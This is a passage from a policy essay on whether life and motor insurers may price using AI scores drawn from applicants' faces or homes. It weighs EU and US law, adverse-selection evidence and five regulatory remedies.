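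A supervisor could use the opinion to ask the insurer in case 4 which features of a house affect premiums and how it would explain them to a driver. The opinion does not forbid the score, and the driver cannot enforce the opinion herself.

A motor insurer that scores houses now has more detailed guidance than a life insurer that scores faces, because the opinion leaves out high-risk systems and the AI Act's duties for those systems have been delayed. Supervisors can still hold the life insurer to the general insurance laws on which the opinion relies.

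### Which rules could stop a score

| Rule | Effect on a face score in life insurance | Effect on the house score | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 GDPR | Could stop automated use without valid consent or a suitable law | Contract exception may allow it | 2018 |
| GDPR right to an explanation | Could stop automated use on a strict reading | Insurer must explain an automated premium | 2018 |
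| Ban on biometric categorisation | Does not cover health | No biometric data | February 2025 |
| Ban on social scoring | Unlikely to apply to one selfie | Arguable, but weak | February 2025 |
| AI Act data duties | Could keep an unsuitable model off the market | Not covered | December 2027 |
| AI Act human oversight | Could reverse individual decisions | Not covered | December 2027 |
| AI Act impact assessment | Mainly documentation | Not covered | December 2027 |
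| EIOPA opinion | Leaves out high-risk systems | Mainly governance and records | August 2025 |

Article 22 is the strongest of these rules for now, but an insurer can satisfy it by obtaining valid consent or by giving underwriters a real say in the decision. After December 2027, the AI Act's data duties could prevent vendors from selling insurers a model trained only on cancer patients, unless the exemption for older systems applies. A vendor with photographs and death records from several hundred thousand life insurance customers could meet those duties more easily. If its model predicted deaths well and showed no unlawful bias, the Act would mostly require the insurer to supervise, document and explain the score.

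## Whether to regulate the inference, the use or the result

Legislators who want to limit photo-based scores can regulate the inference an insurer draws from a picture, how the insurer uses that inference, or the effect on different groups of customers. Insurers argue that any such limit would damage the market. Reformers reply that existing limits fail because models can get around them.

### The insurers' argument

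The case for letting life insurers use photo scores has three premises: pricing by risk is fair and keeps insurance viable, photo scores improve risk prediction, and barring them would cause adverse selection.

Insurers consider it fair for each customer to pay for the risk she brings, since otherwise healthier customers subsidise her. Others think people should share the cost of misfortunes they did not cause. *Will big data lift the veil of ignorance?*, a blog post about a book by the political scientists Torben Iversen and Philipp Rehm, reports that life insurers and others who were free to use more data have already split their customers into narrower groups. Rud and Uberoi point out that biological age partly reflects chronic stress, poor housing and limited access to medical care, so people could pay more because they have been disadvantaged.

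Evidence can't settle which view is right, and legislators use both. EU law lets life insurers price by age but not by sex, although both predict deaths. It is easier to check whether insurance can survive without a given risk factor. The assessment societies that ignored age failed, but the American market for individual health insurance survives without health-based prices because the state supports it. The need to keep insurance viable is therefore a reason to allow risk factors in general, but not every one.

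The second premise has the least evidence behind it. Nobody has published a measurement of how much a photograph adds to what a life insurer already knows about its applicants. *Genetic prediction and adverse selection* (Azevedo, Beauchamp and Karlsson Linnér, 2024) gives a reason not to expect too much. Doctors' formulas for predicting coronary artery disease from non-genetic facts performed about as well in 2023 as in 1998, with modest gains for some groups. Many biological markers also describe a person's present health better than their long-term risk. A life insurer may fix a price for 20 or 30 years, and signs of illness in an applicant's face today could be a poor guide to their health in the second decade.

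### What people do when they learn their genetic risk

The best evidence on the third premise comes from genetic testing. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, notes in *Donʼt ask, donʼt tell* (2019) that legislators wrote most genetic rules before consumer tests became common. The industry therefore worries that more people at high risk may now buy cover without the insurer knowing about the risk.

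People with a very clear genetic risk do behave this way. In *Genetic Adverse Selection*, Oster, Shoulson and colleagues (2009) followed about 1,000 North Americans who had a parent with Huntington's disease and had not taken a genetic test when they joined. Of this group, 25% owned long-term-care insurance, compared with about 10% of the general population. Among those who later learned that they carried the mutation, about half owned it, but this figure is uncertain because only 91 participants took a test and the researchers had to infer the results.

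People who knew they had the mutation had a strong financial reason to buy a policy. The researchers estimated that a typical policy paid back 82 cents for each dollar of premium, but almost $4 for someone who knew she had the mutation.

Oster and colleagues then modelled a market with a single insurer, which stopped selling to ordinary customers once about 3% of people knew they were certain to need care. At the time, the real share would have been only about 0.1% even if everyone eligible had taken a relevant test. Few people take such tests. HDBuzz, a news site about Huntington's research, reports that under 20% of at-risk people in Europe and 5–7% in the United States take the predictive test.

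People also change their behaviour when they learn of weaker risks. *Genetic Testing For Alzheimer's And Long-Term Care Insurance* (Taylor, Cook-Deegan and colleagues, 2010) draws on a trial in which 276 close relatives of Alzheimer's patients learned which variants of the APOE gene they had. Of those with a variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, 23.7% increased their long-term-care cover or planned to, compared with 8.7% of those with the most common combination. These figures include people who only planned to buy more cover and may not have done so, and people who have watched a relative decline may react more strongly than others.

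Azevedo and colleagues studied common diseases using genetic and medical data on nearly 500,000 people in the UK Biobank. They simulated 35-year-olds buying critical-illness cover that lasts until age 65 and pays a lump sum on diagnosis. The simulated customers, but not the insurers, knew their polygenic indexes, which are scores that add up the small effects of a million or more genetic variants.

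The researchers measured selection with an "implicit tax", which is roughly how much more than their own expected claims customers must pay to share a policy with everyone at higher risk. For men buying cover for several diseases, the tax was 31% with today's indexes and between 54% and 244% with the indexes the researchers expect in future. In a separate model of cover for heart conditions, the share of people buying fell from 30% to 21% with today's indexes and to zero with future ones. But if only one person in ten took a test, there was little selection with any of the indexes.

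These results support insurers' concerns about future genetic tests much more than their concerns about photographs. In all three studies, customers knew something about their risk that the insurer did not, but the woman in case 1 does not know that a model estimates her age at 58. She could find out, since FaceAge's developers have released their model, but she would gain little. If the estimate means an 11% higher death rate, a policy priced at $303 would be worth about $336 to her, while a Huntington's carrier gets nearly five times the ordinary return.

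A score as strong as the one in case 3 would be more tempting if applicants could see it. But the 3% tipping point from the Huntington's study does not apply to the 3% of women above the insurer's cut-off. That study's high-risk customers were certain to claim, whereas fewer than 1% of these women would die within a year.

### When the insurer knows more than the applicant

Taylor and colleagues also considered the reverse situation, which they call "adverse underwriting", where only the insurer knows the risk. An applicant who doesn't know why her price is high may think it unfair, even if it matches her risk, and go without cover. The insurer then ends up with mostly low-risk customers, and the people who most need insurance are the least likely to have it. Nobody has tested this with face scores, but it describes cases 1 and 3 better than classic adverse selection does.

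Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez (2026) model a similar problem in *Inverse selection*. In their model, the customer knows her own habits, and the insurer knows how those habits combine with a hidden vulnerability to cause illness. Finely tailored offers let the insurer charge different people different prices, but also reveal some of what it knows. Its profits are much higher if customers infer nothing from the offers. Competition from insurers without the data helps customers and raises total welfare. Making the insurer publish its statistics also helps customers, but lowers total welfare.

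An insurer that doesn't use face scores can lose money when a competitor does. Suppose two companies each charge women of 50 the average expected claim of $303, and a face score can divide the women into two equal groups with expected claims of $250 and $356. One company adopts the score and offers the healthier group a price of $290. If everyone in that group accepts, the other company still collects $303 from each remaining customer but expects to pay out $356, so it expects to lose $53 on each.

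Italian motor insurance provides some evidence of this. *Competing under Information Heterogeneity* (Cosconati, Xin and colleagues, 2026) studied 124,428 policies that new customers bought in the province of Rome between 2013 and 2021. Insurers that rated risk more accurately attracted safer drivers. The less accurate insurers tended to have lower running costs, which helped them stay in business. An insurer that declines to use a good score will therefore not necessarily fail.

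If a law bars both companies in the example from using the score, neither can use it to take the other's healthier customers, and customers who don't know their scores have no new reason to leave. Competitive pressure is therefore a good reason not to rely on individual insurers to hold back voluntarily, but a poor objection to a rule that binds them all.

Cosconati and colleagues simulated something close to such a rule by making every insurer only as accurate as the least accurate one. Average premiums fell by 4.2%, because the better-informed insurers lost their advantage and had to compete harder on price. High-risk drivers were 6.9% better off and low-risk drivers 0.6% worse off.

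Insurers could cite another of the simulations, in which a central bureau combined every company's risk estimates and shared them. Premiums fell by 21.6%, although high-risk drivers were much worse off. Neither result transfers easily to life insurance. Italian drivers must buy liability cover and insurers may not refuse them, while a healthy person who finds life insurance too expensive can go without it.

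The third premise is therefore weak for today's face scores. It would be stronger if accurate scores were widely available to consumers but insurers could not use them.

### If the law bans a trait but allows its predictor

Reformers start from the laws that already restrict insurers' use of a trait. Legislators pass these laws because they think people should not pay more for having the trait, even if it predicts claims. If insurers may use anything that predicts the trait, many of the same people pay more anyway, so a ban on using the trait has to limit the use of its predictors too. Prince and Schwarcz expect the problem to grow as models improve and companies collect more data.

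The argument works well for former cancer patients in the EU, whose faces could reveal a diagnosis that insurers must ignore. It also works for sex. It is much weaker for health in general, because life insurers may usually ask about health and base premiums on it.

Insurers can object that a ban on every proxy would end risk rating, because age, occupation and postcode all predict health. They would be right if health itself were the restricted trait. Almost anything that predicts death from illness does so by tracking health, so a life insurer would have almost nothing left to base prices on.

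The objection fails for narrower traits, because a factor is a proxy only to the extent that it predicts by tracking the trait. Age predicts deaths among people of every race, and roofing is dangerous for both men and women.

A law could also set a limit instead of a total ban. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, a law-journal article, suggests that legislators develop caps on a variable's proxy power as courts and developers learn more. In the earlier worked example, a facial feature lost three-quarters of its apparent effect on claims once the model included the restricted trait. A 25% cap would exclude that feature but allow a postcode variable that lost only a tenth of its effect. Any cap would be somewhat arbitrary. The article would also leave plaintiffs to propose less discriminatory alternatives, provided they can get the testing data. Insurance applicants rarely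 have such data, so a regulator would probably have to propose alternatives for them.

Limiting proxies has drawbacks too. *Classification risk in health insurance* (Holzapfel, 2023) uses a theoretical model to show that barring insurers from using information about behaviour worsens adverse selection on genetic differences. A ban on face scores might have a mild form of this effect if the scores detect habits such as smoking, but life insurers could still ask about smoking and test for it.

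### Five remedies

The first and last remedies in the table regulate the inference, the second and third regulate its use, and outcome tests regulate the result.

| Remedy | Case 1: age estimate | Case 2: syndrome flag | Case 3: mortality score | Case 4: house score | Could a regulator detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count inferences as health data | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Only after finding the score |
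| Bar face scores in underwriting | Barred | Barred | Barred | Needs a separate rule | Often, by swapping photographs |
| Allow only approved factors | Barred unless approved | Barred unless approved | Barred unless approved | Barred unless approved | Usually, if insurers file their formulas |
| Test outcomes by group | Helps only if a group pays too much | Probably too few people to test | Could reveal a sex or race difference | Could reveal an ethnic difference | Yes, with enough data on groups |
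| Right to reasonable inferences | Hard to justify now | Hard to justify | Hard to justify now | Accurate enough, perhaps, but open to challenge | A missing justification, yes; a false one, less easily |

One option is to count inferences as health data, as Washington State's legislature chose to do. The Australian Human Rights Commission wanted something similar for genetic information. In a related proposal, Hoffman (2018) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Data* that American disability laws no longer give full protection and calls for a new mandate that covers predictive data. This could help people whom a company rejects because it expects them to fall ill later, a group the Americans with Disabilities Act may not protect. By contrast, supporters of the leaked Digital Omnibus draft wanted European law to protect a narrower range of inferred data.

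The main drawback of a broad definition is that it can burden companies that have no interest in anyone's health. A definition based on what a company trained its model to predict would be narrower. It would cover a model trained on death records but not an ordinary staff photograph.

This remedy also does less in life insurance than its wording suggests, because a law that lets insurers use health data usually lets them use the score too. A regulator would have to find the score before enforcing the rule, and an insurer could have labelled it "lifestyle" or "fraud". Hoffman has suggested requiring employers to disclose in writing when they use big data to obtain health information. Applying the same duty to insurers would make it riskier for them to keep hidden scores.

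A legislature could regulate the use by forbidding life insurers to refuse or surcharge anyone because of a score from a picture of their face or body. Tiller and the organisations she wrote for supported a similar ban for genetic tests, and the EU has a similar rule for former cancer patients. The usual objection is the one Swiss Re raises about missing information. For photographs, a ban seems likely to do little harm at present, although some applicants would lose a quicker alternative to a medical examination.

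Such a ban is easy to understand but can become outdated. A rule about faces would not cover a score based on the applicant's voice or on the house in case 4. It might also miss a scan used only to choose which health questions to ask.

Breaches would be easier to detect than under most of the other remedies. The regulator could take a completed application, swap the photograph, and have the insurer run both versions. Any difference in price would have to come from the photograph. The method works less well if an underwriter makes the final decision, or if the insurer does not give the regulator the system it uses.

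The law could **allow insurers to use only approved factors**, which is one of the responses Prince and Schwarcz discuss. American individual health insurance already works this way, as does private motor insurance in California under Proposition 103, which voters approved despite a hard campaign by insurers. Of the five remedies, only this one would stop all four scores without anyone having to classify them or show that they harm a group.

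An approved list delays fairer or more accurate factors as well as bad ones, because insurers have to wait for permission to use any new factor. It can also cause adverse selection if it leaves out facts that customers know about themselves. An approved factor can still be a proxy for another trait, as a postcode may be for race.

For life insurance, the wording of the list would be critical, because an entry such as "health" would still permit the photo score. The list would have to specify facts, such as a diagnosis or a blood-pressure reading, and the sources an insurer may get them from. Regulators can check a motor insurer's filed formula against a list fairly easily. Most American states do not approve life insurance prices in advance, so regulators there would need new filings or regular inspections.

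Colorado's regulator has gone furthest with testing outcomes by group. Prince and Schwarcz would require companies to collect and disclose data on protected groups, which would support such testing. The American Council of Life Insurers proposed a much weaker test. The US health department has removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI.

Outcome tests can detect unintended harm, whatever data caused it, but they do little for an individual. The insurer in case 1 would pass such a test if it overcharged women and men of every race equally for looking old. The applicant in case 2 belongs to a group that is probably too small to test.

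Huang and Hooker cite research suggesting that companies invest less in accuracy when they expect a rule requiring equal outcomes. Other work they cite found that a fair model of claims costs doesn't guarantee fair prices, because insurers also adjust prices to what customers will pay. Tests should therefore examine the final premium as well as the model. Whether a regulator detects a breach also depends on which statistics it uses, as the conflicting results for the Illinois motor insurers showed.

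In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute argued that European data-protection law gives people more control over the data they supply than over the conclusions companies draw from it. They proposed a right to reasonable inferences. It would apply to high-risk inferences, which invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, are hard to verify, and affect important decisions.

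Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the decision and acceptable to use in it, and whether the data and methods are reliable. The person concerned could then challenge an unreasonable inference.

In case 1, the insurer would have to defend using a selfie when it already knows the applicant's age, and its evidence comes mostly from patients. In case 2, it would have to defend a flag that is usually wrong. In case 3, the insurer could defend itself better after a large study of its own customers. In case 4, the motor insurer has some evidence that houses predict accidents, but it would still have to explain why it is acceptable to judge a driver by her home, which most of the other remedies would not require.

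The difficulty is deciding what counts as acceptable. There are agreed measures of accuracy, but two reasonable regulators could disagree about the house. Vendors would probably resist the disclosures, since SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet both went to court over less demanding ones. A regulator could easily see that an insurer had filed no justification, but it would need the insurer's data or an independent study to discover that a justification was false.

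For life insurance, the most useful part of this proposal is the duty to produce evidence first. New York already expects something similar. A legislature could bar an insurer from using face scores in decisions about cover or price until it shows, with data on insurance applicants, how much the scores add to the information it already has. Photograph swaps could then reveal insurers that ignored the rule, and outcome tests could check the scores that regulators allowed. Regulating motor insurance would take less new work, because other states could copy California's list of approved factors.
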